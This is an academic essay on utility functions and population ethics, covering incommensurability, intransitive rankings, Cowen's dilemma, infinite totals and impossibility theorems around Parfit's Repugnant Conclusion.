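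The proof depends on the quantity that takes priority being continuous. If that quantity comes in whole numbers, as killings do, a utility function can represent the ranking. One such function is V = −K + W/(W + 1), where K is the number of killings and W is total welfare (zero or more). The last term is always less than 1, so no amount of welfare makes up for an additional killing.

But the priority disappears once we consider gambles. Raising W from 1 to 9 raises V by 0.4, so someone who maximises expected V will accept an almost 40 per cent chance of a killing to achieve it. To keep the priority absolute, she would have to refuse even the smallest chance of a killing, and so give up the continuity axiom. She would also have to ban ice cream vans, because every journey carries a tiny risk of running over a child. Few people would go that far, which suggests that most values that seem to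 have absolute priority just have a very large weight.

### Options that cannot be ranked

The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose Maya has this choice, knows a good deal about both lives, and judges that neither would be better for her. The law firm then offers her another £500 a year. The raise makes the law career better than it was, so if the two careers had been equally good, law would now be better than music. But Maya can reasonably think that it still isn't. In that case the two careers were not equally good, and since neither was better, no pair of numbers can represent how they compare.

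Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument and applied it to accounting and skydiving in *The possibility of parity* (2002). The argument doesn't require Maya to be indifferent to money, since a raise of £100,000 might well decide the question.

Maya may not know which career is better, as is often true of real choices. If that fully explains her indecision, the small-improvement argument fails. But if her evidence were evenly balanced between the careers, adding £500 to one should make her favour it, and it doesn't seem to. A defender of this reply must also say that she can't weigh her evidence that finely.

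Broome thinks the trouble is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the question. Similarly, "at least as good as" may have borderline cases, so that it is neither true nor false that law is better than music. We could make the phrase precise in several ways, and each would give a complete ranking.

Chang argues that two things can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out her argument. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, until we reach one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so can be compared with him. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect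 can't turn things we can compare into things we can't, so if we work back up the series, we can also compare Mozart with Michelangelo. Her argument is a little too much like the one that removing a single grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. Even if hers fails, the small-improvement argument doesn't depend on it.

Raz also held that some relationships require us to refuse a comparison. Most people would be indignant if somebody offered them money to leave their husband or wife for a month. Raz thought that part of being a companion is believing that companionship and money can't be compared. He did not think companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. His view explains the indignation, but people do accept jobs abroad for the salary, and their marriages often survive.

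### Rankings that run in a circle

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin found cases in which people's judgements form a circle. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes one of Rachels's sequences, which runs from A to Z. A is a year of excruciating agony, and B is a hundred years of slightly less intense pain. At each later step the pain is again slightly weaker but lasts a hundred times as long, until Z is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each step seems worse than the one before, so if "worse than" is transitive, Z is worse than A. Yet many people would choose the mild pain, however long it lasted, over the agony.

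Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, reports asking thousands of people a similar pair of questions. The first is whether they would prefer a pain or a slightly weaker one that lasts two, three or five times as long. The second is whether they would prefer a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, which they later forget, or one with sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that over 95 per cent prefer the shorter pain and over 95 per cent prefer the sixteen bites. Enough small steps like the one in the first question lead from one life to the other, so the two answers contradict each other if betterness is transitive.

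Rachels (1998) argues in full that "better than" isn't transitive. Temkin used to agree, but now calls these arguments impossibility results, because we have to give up either transitivity or one of the two judgements, and each is hard to give up. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who keeps deciding which one to drop and then catching it.

A utility function gives each outcome a score of its own. This is possible if how good an outcome is depends only on what is in it, and betterness must then be transitive because "larger than" is. But on Temkin's diagnosis, what matters may depend on which outcomes we are comparing. When two pains are almost equally intense, we multiply intensity by length. When one would ruin a life and the other is a minor nuisance, we don't. If both practices are right, an outcome has no score independent of the alternatives to it.

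A less drastic explanation is that people are making a mistake. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity* attributes the circle to a known shortcut in decision-making. On this account, when two options are very similar in one respect, people ignore that respect and decide on the other. They would then ignore the drop in intensity at each of Rachels's 25 steps, although those drops add up to the difference between agony and mild pain.

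A function that avoids the circle shows which judgement we would have to revise. Suppose that intensity falls by 3 points at each step, from 100 in A to 25 in Z, and that t years at intensity i have a badness of i × t/(t + 1). The badness of a pain then approaches its intensity as it lasts longer, but never reaches it.

| Pain | Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 50 |
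| B | 97 | 100 | 96 |
| C | 94 | 10,000 | 94 |
| Z | 25 | 10⁵⁰ | 25 |

A is now worse than Z, as most people think, but C is less bad than B, even though C lasts a hundred times as long and hurts almost as much. Any function that makes A worse than Z will have a step like this somewhere. The shortcut explains why we overlook small differences in intensity, but it is still hard to believe that 10,000 years of near-torture is better than 100.

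In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang proposes another way out of arguments with this structure. At some point in the sequence, two neighbours may be on a par, so we can't chain the comparisons together. For this to work, they must stay on a par however long the weaker pain lasts. Chang grants that parity doesn't usually behave this way, since a big enough raise would settle most career choices, but she thinks it might in a sequence like this. Her solution replaces the circular ranking with an incomplete one, which is easier to accept.

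### Money pumps

The circle of paid swaps that Armstrong warned about is called a money pump. In Rachels's sequence, someone who faces Z would pay a little to face Y instead, then a little more to face X, and so on until she faced A. She would then pay to go back to Z, and her 26 payments would have gained her nothing.

Incomplete rankings have a similar problem. Suppose Maya chooses music over law. A law firm then offers her a slightly worse job than the law job she turned down, and since she can't rank it against music, she may take it. Next, an orchestra offers her a slightly worse job than her first orchestra job, and she may take that as well. Finally, she pays £100 to return to her first orchestra job, which is clearly better. Each move was permissible, but she ends up in the same job with £100 less.

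The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies. One is that part of what makes a career worth choosing is sticking to it, so the reasons for choosing either career are also reasons against constant switching. Broome thinks that when Maya gave up music for law, she also decided for law over any worse job in music. She can change her mind, but then she has to disown her earlier choice. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, we can give ourselves a new reason to keep to one by committing to it.

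Maya could also protect herself with a simple rule of never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down or given up. The drawback is that what she may do now depends on what she did before. Somebody with a circular ranking can't protect herself so easily. Given a free choice among all 26 pains, she has no acceptable option even before any trading starts, because each pain is worse than another on the list. Maya can always choose something that isn't worse than anything else on offer. Money pumps are therefore a serious objection to circular rankings and a fairly weak one to incomplete rankings.

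### Several functions instead of one

Someone with an incomplete ranking can keep most of the machinery of utility by using a set of functions. One option is then better than another only if it has the higher number on every function in the set. Two functions are enough for Maya, one that gives more weight to security and one that gives more weight to music:

| Function | Law | Law with the raise | Music |
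|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on security | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| More weight on music | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Law with the raise is better than law without it on both functions, but neither version of law is better or worse than music. The ranking is transitive and satisfies independence, and someone who thinks "better" is vague can treat each function as one way of making it precise. Peter Eckersley has proposed partial rankings of this kind for machines.

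Using a set of functions commits us to one side of some disputes. In a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a coin toss decides Maya's career, and she must choose between two bets. With the first, heads means law with the raise and tails means music with an equally small raise, each raise being worth one unit on both functions. With the second, heads means music and tails means law, with no raise either way. The first bet has the higher expected value on both functions (9.5 to 8.5, and 8 to 7), so she should take it, and Hare agrees. But however the coin lands, the first bet won't give her a better career than the second would have, and philosophers still disagree about whether she has any reason to prefer it.

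### Case-by-case judgement

Values are incommensurable if we can't measure them on a single scale. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known twentieth-century defender of this idea, thought that people have many ultimate ends, such as liberty and equality, and that no formula can settle every conflict between them. Having several values doesn't prove that they are incommensurable, since the function that added cultures to welfare measured both on one scale. To support Berlin's view, we need particular cases in which no exchange rate between values seems right, and choices like Maya's are the best evidence that such cases exist.

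The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended a more radical view, particularism, on which moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. A feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another. People's enjoyment is usually a reason to do something, but many of us think a public hanging is worse if the crowd enjoys it. A formula that adds the same amount for every pleasure gets one of these cases wrong.

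This is a good argument against short formulas, but it doesn't rule out a utility function. If Dancy's case-by-case judgements put all outcomes in a consistent order, some function may still represent that order, although it would be useless for deciding what to do in a new case. To show that no function exists, a particularist also needs to show that some options can't be ranked, or that one of the other failures above occurs.

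### Cowen's dilemma

The economist Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, argued that any theory which ranks all outcomes and cares about total welfare runs into trouble. He showed that no theory can satisfy four conditions:

1. It ranks every pair of outcomes.
2. More total welfare makes an outcome better in at least one respect.
3. No single value can outweigh all the others merely because there is enough of it.
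4. No value ever reaches a point where even a very large addition counts for almost nothing.

Suppose world A has a flourishing culture, freedom and modest welfare, and scores 1,000 points. World B has only welfare, to which we keep adding a trillion units at a time. If every trillion adds at least some fixed amount to B's score, however small, B will eventually overtake A, which violates the third condition. To prevent this, the number of points each trillion adds has to shrink. Suppose that w trillion units are worth 900 × w/(w + 1) points, so that B never reaches 900. The first trillion adds 450 points, the hundredth adds about 0.09 and the thousandth adds less than 0.001. By then, the slightest loss of culture outweighs a trillion units of welfare, which violates the fourth condition. Cowen proves in an appendix that this always happens, because a sequence of numbers that keeps rising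 but stays below a ceiling must rise by less and less.

The richer functions in the last section illustrate both sides of the dilemma. If we add k points for each culture, enough welfare can outweigh the loss of every culture. On the variable-value view, extra lives eventually add almost nothing. Giving culture absolute priority doesn't help either, because then the smallest gain in culture outweighs any amount of welfare.

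Cowen thinks the fourth condition is the easiest to give up. It may not be so bad if welfare sometimes counts for very little, provided everything else still matters. But he doubts that any particular limit will work. Some theories limit only the value of adding people, or of adding people whose lives are barely worth living. He answers with a case in which everyone already exists and is happy. We can either make twenty million people fantastically happy or make everybody's chair very slightly more comfortable. If there are enough people, the chairs produce more welfare, and neither limit applies.

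In another of his cases, a disease is about to kill everyone. Dialysis would give them all thirty more years, but it would be so expensive that their lives would be barely worth living. A cure would give two billion people thirty happy years, but most of the others would die at once. If the population is large enough, total wellbeing is again higher with dialysis, and neither choice creates new people.

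One could set the limit so high that it matters only for astronomically large amounts of welfare. That would be easy to accept, but it wouldn't free Jones from the transmitter room, since a million or so slightly disappointed football fans are enough to keep him there. A limit low enough to rescue him may also make us undervalue a vaccine that does a little good for each of a billion people. A rule based on how much each person gains or loses could treat the two cases differently, but it wouldn't be a limit on total welfare.

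### Utilitarianism as a model with a limited range

Peter McLaughlin's 2022 essay *The train to crazy town* applies this dilemma to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement accept some surprising implications of utilitarianism but want to "get off the train" before it reaches the strangest ones. One of the stranger implications involves a button that has a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the welfare in existence and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Each press raises expected welfare by 2 per cent, so someone who maximises expected welfare will keep pressing. After ten presses, expected welfare is up by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

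McLaughlin points out that the later stops need no new premises. The same willingness to add up small amounts takes us from the first stop to the last, so there may be nowhere to get off in between. Effective altruists can't simply decide that welfare stops mattering when the numbers get large, since their central claim is that large numbers matter. Their other option is to give up the first condition and accept that some outcomes can't be ranked. Utilitarianism would then be a model, useful for some problems and unreliable for others. McLaughlin quotes Berlin: "Utilitarian solutions are sometimes wrong, but, I suspect, more often beneficent."

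Cowen later suggested something similar in an interview with MacAskill. He thought utilitarian reasoning works well for medium-sized questions, such as whether rent control does any good, but not for how to live your own life or for the whole of nature. McLaughlin thinks size is the wrong boundary, because calculation is especially useful in choosing between charities, some of which do far more good than others. But he has no rule of his own for where the model stops working, and argues that there can't be one, since any such rule would face the same dilemma. He borrows Williams's idea that we can have good reason to draw a line somewhere without having good reason to draw it in any particular place.

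Unrankable outcomes get us out of the dilemma only if enough goes unranked. Suppose we value a culture at k units of welfare and use a set of functions, one for each k from 1,000 to 10,000. A gain of 5,000 units then can't be ranked against the loss of a culture. But a gain of 10,001 is better on every function, so a large enough gain still outweighs every culture there is. To prevent this, k must have no upper limit. Any gain of 1,000 units or more, even a trillion trillion, is then unrankable against the loss of a culture. This avoids both sides of the dilemma, since every extra unit still makes an outcome better, by an amount that never shrinks. But it means we could never say that ending a famine was worth the loss of one small culture.

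This is why Cowen called giving up the first condition "a surrender, not a solution". He added that the crowded world seems repugnant only because we think we can compare it with a better one. The complaint is partly unfair, because an incomplete ranking still rules out some options. Sen distinguished between choosing an option that is at least as good as every other, which Maya can't do, and choosing one that isn't worse than any other, which she can. She may choose to be a lawyer or a clarinettist, but she shouldn't turn down the raise. That is probably enough guidance for private choices. A government deciding between a dam and the valley it would flood may need more, and it will get very little from a theory on which most large trade-offs can't be ranked.

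### Infinite totals

Total utilitarianism has a problem if the universe contains infinitely many people, as some mainstream cosmological theories suggest. If there is one person at welfare 1 on each of infinitely many planets, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no finite value. The total is still infinite if everyone's welfare doubles or if any finite number of people die, so it doesn't reflect the improvement or the loss.

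In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) proposes solving this with the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely many different infinite numbers. We go through the planets in some order and keep a running total of their welfare. If each planet has welfare 1, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, and so on. Ord treats this whole sequence as a number, ω, rather than asking what number it approaches. If each planet has welfare 2, the sequence is 2, 4, 6, …, which is 2ω. If each has welfare 1 except the first, which is empty, the sequence is 0, 1, 2, …, which is ω − 1. Doubling everyone's welfare therefore doubles the total, and losing one person lowers it by 1.

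Hyperreal numbers can also represent some rankings that real numbers can't. If we score an outcome as ω times its level of liberty plus its welfare, any real gain in liberty outweighs every finite gain in welfare, as absolute priority requires. But any real chance of such a gain also outweighs every finite gain in welfare, so we would still have to ban ice cream vans. Ord's infinite totals share this feature, known as fanaticism, in which any chance of infinite value, however small, beats any finite good. He suspects that the solution is to limit how much morality can demand of us, not to change the totals.

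Some economists and decision theorists avoid infinite totals by putting a ceiling on utility or by giving less weight to welfare further in the future. Ord thinks it would be rash to change our values about ordinary cases just to make the mathematics work. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants a ceiling only to avoid infinite totals, but Cowen's reasons had nothing to do with infinity.

Ord's totals also depend on where people are. This is more awkward for total utilitarians, who normally think that location makes no difference. Suppose every planet has 99 happy people, at welfare 1, and one miserable person, at −1. The total is 98ω. If the proportions are reversed, it is −98ω. These totals seem right, but both worlds contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, so we could turn the first world into the second just by moving people around.

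Other methods can avoid this only by accepting a different problem. Imagine infinitely many people at welfare level 1 and infinitely many at 0, and raise one person from 0 to 1. The outcome should be better, since someone gains and nobody loses. But there are still infinitely many people at each level, so we could have produced the same pattern by rearranging the original population. We must either deny that helping the person was an improvement or accept that rearranging people can make a world better. Ord accepts the second option. His method also needs a starting point for the count, and physics gives us no reason to think that space has a centre.

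Some totals also depend on an arbitrary choice. If the first planet has welfare 1, the second −2, the third 3 and the fourth −4, the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. Whether this sequence counts as a positive or a negative infinite number depends on whether we give priority to the odd places or the even ones, and we would have to make infinitely many such choices. Ord prefers to say that one world is definitely better only if it comes out better however we make them, much as Maya accepts only the rankings on which both of her functions agree. The resulting ranking is incomplete. Other mathematicians have shown that this is hard to avoid even for a single endless series of welfare levels. Suppose that a ranking always counts a gain to someone as an improvement if nobody loses, and treats two series as equally good if they differ only by swapping finitely many places. Then it either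 leaves some pairs unranked or depends on the axiom of choice, which implies that a complete ranking exists but doesn't specify one.

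## Whether the Repugnant Conclusion counts against total utilitarianism

Many philosophers reject total utilitarianism because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of barely happy people is better than any population with excellent lives. But this conclusion also follows from premises that don't require adding up welfare, and many critics of the total view accept most of those premises.

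### The mere addition argument

Parfit gave an argument of this kind in *Reasons and Persons*. It starts with a population of very happy people and adds others whose lives are worth living but less good, without affecting anyone in the original group. Parfit called this mere addition, and it doesn't seem to make things worse. The next step makes everyone equally well off, at a level slightly above the new average, which seems to make things better. The result is a bigger population with lower average welfare than the original, and repeating the two steps eventually leads to a population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

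The argument has a gap, because mere addition may make an outcome neither better nor worse without leaving it exactly as good. An outcome that improves on the enlarged population then needn't be better than the original, just as a raise can improve Maya's law job without making it better than her job in music.

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes the gap by supposing that the original people also gain a little when the others join them. This is his example, with the populations divided by a thousand and the last step split in two:

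| World | Who lives there | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 |
| Mixed | The same 1,000 at 101, and 99,000 others at 1 | 200,000 |
| Equal | The same 100,000 people as in Mixed, all at 2 | 200,000 |
| Large | The same 100,000 people, all at 3 | 300,000 |

Mixed is better than Small, because everyone in Small gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. Equal seems at least as good as Mixed, because it has the same average welfare without the inequality. Large is better than Equal, because everyone is better off. So Large is better than Small.

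Huemer supports the first step with a principle he finds almost irresistible, that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would prefer the first out of self-interest. Even people who think we should ignore those who exist in only one of the worlds should prefer Mixed, since the 1,000 people who exist in both are better off there.

The argument still works if the people in Large are at 1.01 instead of 3, which gives them a total of 101,000, only just more than Small's. Mixed could then have the original people at 100.1 and the newcomers at 0.005, for an average slightly below 1.01. Huemer takes this to support the total view as a whole, but someone who adds up the square roots of people's welfare can accept every step too. The steps therefore support the Repugnant Conclusion, which total utilitarians find embarrassing, but not quite the whole total view.

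Temkin and Rachels think "better than" isn't transitive, so they would deny that the steps together lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer has a reply besides the money pump. Suppose there are four unrelated things, and A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. Having A and C is better than having B and D, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But having B and D is also better than having A and C, because B is better than C and D is better than A. Each pair is better than the other, which is absurd. Temkin can answer that values which depend on what we compare them with don't combine in this way, but he then has to give up another principle that seems obvious.

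### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Arrhenius has turned puzzles like this into theorems. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents the simplest, which shows that no complete and transitive ranking of populations can satisfy four conditions, other things being equal:

1. **Quality.** At least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
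2. **Inequality Aversion.** Take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any number of people at the high level. For some larger number of people at the low level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups were at the middle level.
3. **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
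4. **Dominance Addition.** Adding people with lives worth living, while making everyone else better off, doesn't make a population worse.

Suppose that Small is the excellent population in the Quality condition, and that 3 is a very low level of welfare. The Quality condition then implies that Small is at least as good as Large. Dominance Addition implies that Mixed is at least as good as Small. Inequality Aversion implies that Equal is at least as good as Mixed, if 99,000 people at the low level are enough for it to apply. Egalitarian Dominance implies that Large is better than Equal. So Large is better than Small, which contradicts the Quality condition.

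Changing the numbers doesn't help. If 1,000 people at 100 aren't enough to satisfy the Quality condition, we can start with a population that is, and if 99,000 newcomers are too few for Inequality Aversion, we can add more.

Each theory of population ethics therefore has to break at least one condition:

| View | Small | Mixed | Equal | Large | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | Quality |
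| Priority (square roots) | 10,000 | 109,050 | 141,421 | 173,205 | Quality |
| Average | 100 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Dominance Addition |
| Critical level of 10 | 90,000 | −800,000 | −800,000 | −700,000 | Dominance Addition |

The total view satisfies three of the theorem's four conditions and fails only Quality. Anyone who insists on Quality must give up one of the other three conditions or the assumption that we can rank all populations. The theorem therefore neither proves nor refutes the total view, and the Repugnant Conclusion is a good objection to it only if we are more confident of Quality than of whatever we would give up instead.

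This is also a problem for people who think things other than welfare matter. Arrhenius points out in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that the conditions assume everything else is equal, so someone who also values freedom or justice still needs a view about populations that differ only in welfare.

Inequality Aversion is a weaker condition than its name suggests, though it looks like the most doubtful premise. In the step from Mixed to Equal, a thousand people lose 99 units each so that 99,000 others can gain one each, and anyone who would free Jones from the transmitter room has reason to object. But a theory could require that a hundred people rise from 0 to 10 before one person falls from 20 to 10, and still satisfy the condition. Arrhenius also derives it from Non-Elitism, which uses gentler steps. In each one, one of the best-off people drops slightly, say from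 101 to 100, and some number of the worst-off rise to 100. That person loses no more than each of the others gains, so people who object to sacrificing a few for tiny benefits have no obvious complaint.

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to leave some pairs of populations unranked. Eckersley proves that we need to leave at least two pairs unranked. Suppose we refuse to rank only Equal against Mixed and keep the other three verdicts. Mixed is at least as good as Small, Small is at least as good as Large, and Large is better than Equal. It follows that Mixed is better than Equal, which ranks the pair we refused to rank. If we also refuse to rank Small against Large, the contradiction disappears. But then we can no longer say that Small is better than Large, which is what most people who find the conclusion repugnant wanted to say. Eckersley still wants machines to use partial rankings,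 because we don't know which condition to give up.

### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer, Ng and the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö think we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion, partly because they think the alternatives are so bad, but they also give positive arguments for it. Ng described the variable-value view, which avoids the conclusion, but he prefers the total view.

One of Huemer's arguments begins with Sue, whose welfare is 10 while she watches a music video or eats a cucumber sandwich. If she does both at once for five minutes, her welfare is 20 for five minutes. If she does one after the other, it is 10 for ten minutes, which seems no worse, since she enjoys the same things. Now suppose that Sue only watches the video, and Mary eats the sandwich. This seems no worse either, since neither woman matters more than the other. We have doubled the number of people and halved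 each person's welfare without making the outcome worse, and we can repeat the step.

The last step is easy to accept if Mary exists anyway, but Huemer needs a case in which Sue ceases to exist after the video and Mary comes into existence to eat the sandwich. He argues that each five-minute period is equally good, so the totals must be equal. People will reject this if they think that the end of Sue's life is a loss but Mary's never existing would not be, or that the value of a life depends on more than the value of its moments.

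Huemer also appeals to human survival. If we discovered that many more people had lived in the past than we thought, we would not have less reason to prevent a nuclear war. So future lives don't seem to lose value because many people have already lived, and it would be odd if lives lost value because many people live elsewhere in space. This is a good argument against variable-value views. It gives less support to the claim that lives at welfare 3 can add up to something better than Small, because most of the people we want to save from nuclear war have higher welfare than that.

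Tännsjö suggests asking whether you would rather be certain of living in Large or have a small chance of living in Small and otherwise cease to exist. If the chance is one in a hundred, the gamble has an expected welfare of 1, and the certain life has a welfare of 3. The test resembles Harsanyi's, but Harsanyi's observer was sure to be somebody and so considered only average welfare. Adding the possibility of being nobody makes the test favour total welfare. However, on Harsanyi's scale the certain life is better by definition, so preferring the gamble would only show that the certain life's welfare wasn't 3.

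A more cautious way to accept the conclusion is to deny that it should affect what we do. In *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*, Armstrong suggests multiplying average welfare by the logarithm of the population. With base-10 logarithms, Small scores 100 × 3 = 300 and Large scores 3 × 5 = 15. It would take 10¹⁰⁰ people at welfare 3 to match Small, so in practice we would always spend our resources on fewer and happier people. But Mixed scores only 10, so this function is inconsistent with the first step of Huemer's argument.

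Armstrong thinks one could prefer a smaller, happier population even if it took four times the resources to make each person twice as happy. The choice might then be between 1,000 people at happiness level 100 and 4,000 at 50. But we could get from the first to the second by Huemer's steps. We would raise the 1,000 to 101, add 3,000 people at 1, and then put everyone at 50, which raises total happiness as well as equalizing it. Anyone who accepts that each step is an improvement has to prefer the 4,000.

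### The last opera

Armstrong also objects more directly to the argument. On the way from Small to Large, people lose their last opera, their last football match and their last copy of *The Lord of the Rings*, because these bring more enjoyment than lives in Large have room for. Would we be sure each time that a more equal society was worth the loss? Parfit's version may have very many steps, and we have to be right about all of them. If we are 99 per cent sure of each of a hundred steps, and our doubts about them are independent, we should be only about 37 per cent sure of the whole chain.

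The doubts probably aren't independent, since the reasons for sharing welfare more equally are much the same at each step, and Huemer's version needs only a few steps. But with so few steps, all the losses come at once. In the move from Mixed to Equal, a thousand people give up nearly everything that makes their lives excellent, and nobody else gets any of it, because a life at welfare 2 doesn't include things like opera. Someone who shares Armstrong's worry can reject this move without claiming that inequality is good, because she thinks excellent things matter in a way that the welfare numbers don't measure.

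Parfit once defended a view he called perfectionism, on which the loss of one of the best things in life makes a change bad even if it brings a great net benefit to the people affected. Huemer replies that it could then be more important for a few people to hear Mozart than for millions to have food and medical care. And if Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, it is hard to see why nothing could make up for losing Mozart but keeping Haydn. Parfit admitted that the view sometimes seemed crazy even to him.

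Late in his life, Parfit proposed a milder response. Suppose some people are at a welfare level of 101 and others at 95, and we can put everyone at 99. Parfit claimed that neither outcome is better, because the second is more equal and has more welfare, but the best lives are slightly worse. He called the two outcomes "imprecisely equally good". This relation isn't transitive, so we can still say that a long series of such steps ends with a much worse population than it started with. Parfit conceded that his verdict on the single step was implausible, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe.

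Arrhenius doubts that this step involves any conflict. The people who rise from 95 to 99 may be getting more of the best things in life, and they may outnumber those who lose. Or the step may spread pain more evenly while everyone keeps the same opera and friendships.

People in Large may still have their opera, because pain can also make a life barely worth living. Arrhenius imagines someone whose sixty splendid years are followed by twenty years of horrible suffering, leaving a life barely worth living overall. Parfit called a world of such lives "Roller-Coaster Z", as opposed to "Drab Z", where people have only muzak and potatoes. He thought some versions of the conclusion were much less repugnant than others, and he left the roller-coaster version open. But suppose we accept that a huge roller-coaster population at welfare level 2 is better than Small. By Egalitarian Dominance, a drab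 population of the same size at level 3 is better still. So we can't accept one version and reject the other, unless no drab life is better than a roller-coaster life that is worth living. That would be strange, since we can make a roller-coaster life as close to worthless as we like by adding bad days.

Armstrong also objects that "more equal" means little when welfare has no defined scale. This would be a problem for arguments that compare averages, but Arrhenius, in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, gets a similar result from much weaker assumptions about measurement. The theorem about the four conditions doesn't use totals or averages, only judgments about which lives are better than others and which are worth living.

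### Who already exists

Another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to consider who already exists. Armstrong suggests that if a poorer population existed alongside us, we might have to share what we have, even if that meant losing the last copy of the film *Akira*. But no such population exists, and we can refuse to create one because we might then have to make such sacrifices.

This idea has a theoretical basis in the philosopher Jan Narveson's principle that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody. Large is worse than Small for the original 1,000 people. According to Narveson, it isn't better for the other 99,000, because they have no level of welfare in a world where they never exist. So Small is better. The principle matches how many people think about having children, and it explains why the empty parts of the universe don't seem tragic.

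But the principle gives a circular ranking. Mixed is better than Small, because the original people gain and nobody loses. Large is better than Mixed, because the same 100,000 people live in both and have more welfare and more equality in Large. Yet Small is better than Large.

*The Paradoxes Of Future Generations And Normative Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) considers whether the circle disappears if we ask what to do instead of which world is better. If the 1,000 people can foresee that creating the newcomers will oblige them to share, they can stay in Small. But if they can choose freely among all three worlds, then whichever they choose, another is better according to the principle. To settle on Small, they need an extra rule, such as ignoring any world that they would be obliged to leave once they got there.

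The principle has worse results in other cases. Suppose we could make ourselves slightly happier by creating ten billion people who live in constant agony. Huemer notes that on Narveson's view this would be an improvement, since we gain and the sufferers, who have no level of welfare in the world without them, are not made worse off. A defender can say that we should count the suffering of possible people but not their happiness, but she then has to explain the difference. The principle doesn't even rule out the Repugnant Conclusion. If the people in Large were all different from the people in Small, neither world would be better for anybody, so the principle would give us no reason to choose Small.

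Huemer thinks that views of this kind reflect a bias towards people who already exist. In his example, Jon and Mary have two children and are deciding whether to have a third, who would have a good life but make theirs slightly worse. A friend says it would be better not to. They have Sally anyway, and everything turns out as expected. Twenty years later, at dinner with the family, the friend says it would have been better if Sally had never been born. The first remark sounds reasonable and the second sounds outrageous, but if one is true, so is the other. Huemer trusts our reaction to the second, because he thinks we find it hard to sympathise with someone who doesn't exist yet. But affection for someone who does exist could distort our judgement just as easily. We have to revise one of the two reactions, but the example doesn't show which one.

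### What a life barely worth living is like

How repugnant the conclusion seems depends on what we imagine the lives in Large are like. Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg have suggested that privileged people in rich countries typically have lives that are only barely worth living. If so, people in Large live about as well as those privileged people do, while people in Small are far happier than anyone we know, and it is much less obvious that Small is better.

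We may also be picturing lives that are worse than the ones the Repugnant Conclusion describes. Huemer thinks we could easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2. A hundred thousand people at −1 would have a total welfare of −100,000, which would appall a total utilitarian too. Parfit's standard illustration, a lifetime of muzak and potatoes, might be so boring that it isn't worth living, in which case it wouldn't be an example of a life barely worth living.

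These points weaken the example more than they weaken the objection. The total view implies the same conclusion about any level of welfare above zero, so if ordinary comfortable lives are at 3, a critic can ask about lives at 0.01. She can also use Parfit's example of animals with slight pleasures, such as cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun. These lives don't seem bad, but many people would still choose a thousand excellent human lives over any number of them.

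A more radical reply is that a life may be worth living only relative to some alternative. There would then be no fixed zero point for welfare, and the Repugnant Conclusion would be ill-defined. But total utilitarians can't use this reply, because they need a fixed zero to compare total welfare across populations of different sizes.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Suppose we accept that Large is better than Small, and then add to Large 1,000 people who live in torment at −100. The total in Large falls from 300,000 to 200,000, which is still twice the total in Small. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) calls this kind of result the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The conclusion is that, for any population with excellent lives and any number of people in terrible suffering, there is a better population made up of those sufferers and enough people whose lives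 are barely worth living.

Arrhenius thinks one could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion by giving more weight to suffering than to happiness. But a fixed weight isn't enough. If each unit of suffering counts ten times, the thousand tormented people subtract a million units, and 400,000 people with a welfare of 3 each add 1.2 million. To avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, we have to limit how much barely happy lives can be worth in total, or hold that some amount of torment can't be outweighed by any number of them.

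Both options face a problem from another theorem, in which Arrhenius replaces the Quality condition with a weaker one. The weaker condition is roughly that adding some number of people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of people in torment along with any number of barely happy people. He proves that this condition cannot hold together with four others. Two are Egalitarian Dominance and Non-Elitism. The third is that enough people rising from barely happy to very happy can make up for one person becoming slightly worse off. The fourth is that, for some number of people with bad lives, adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living.

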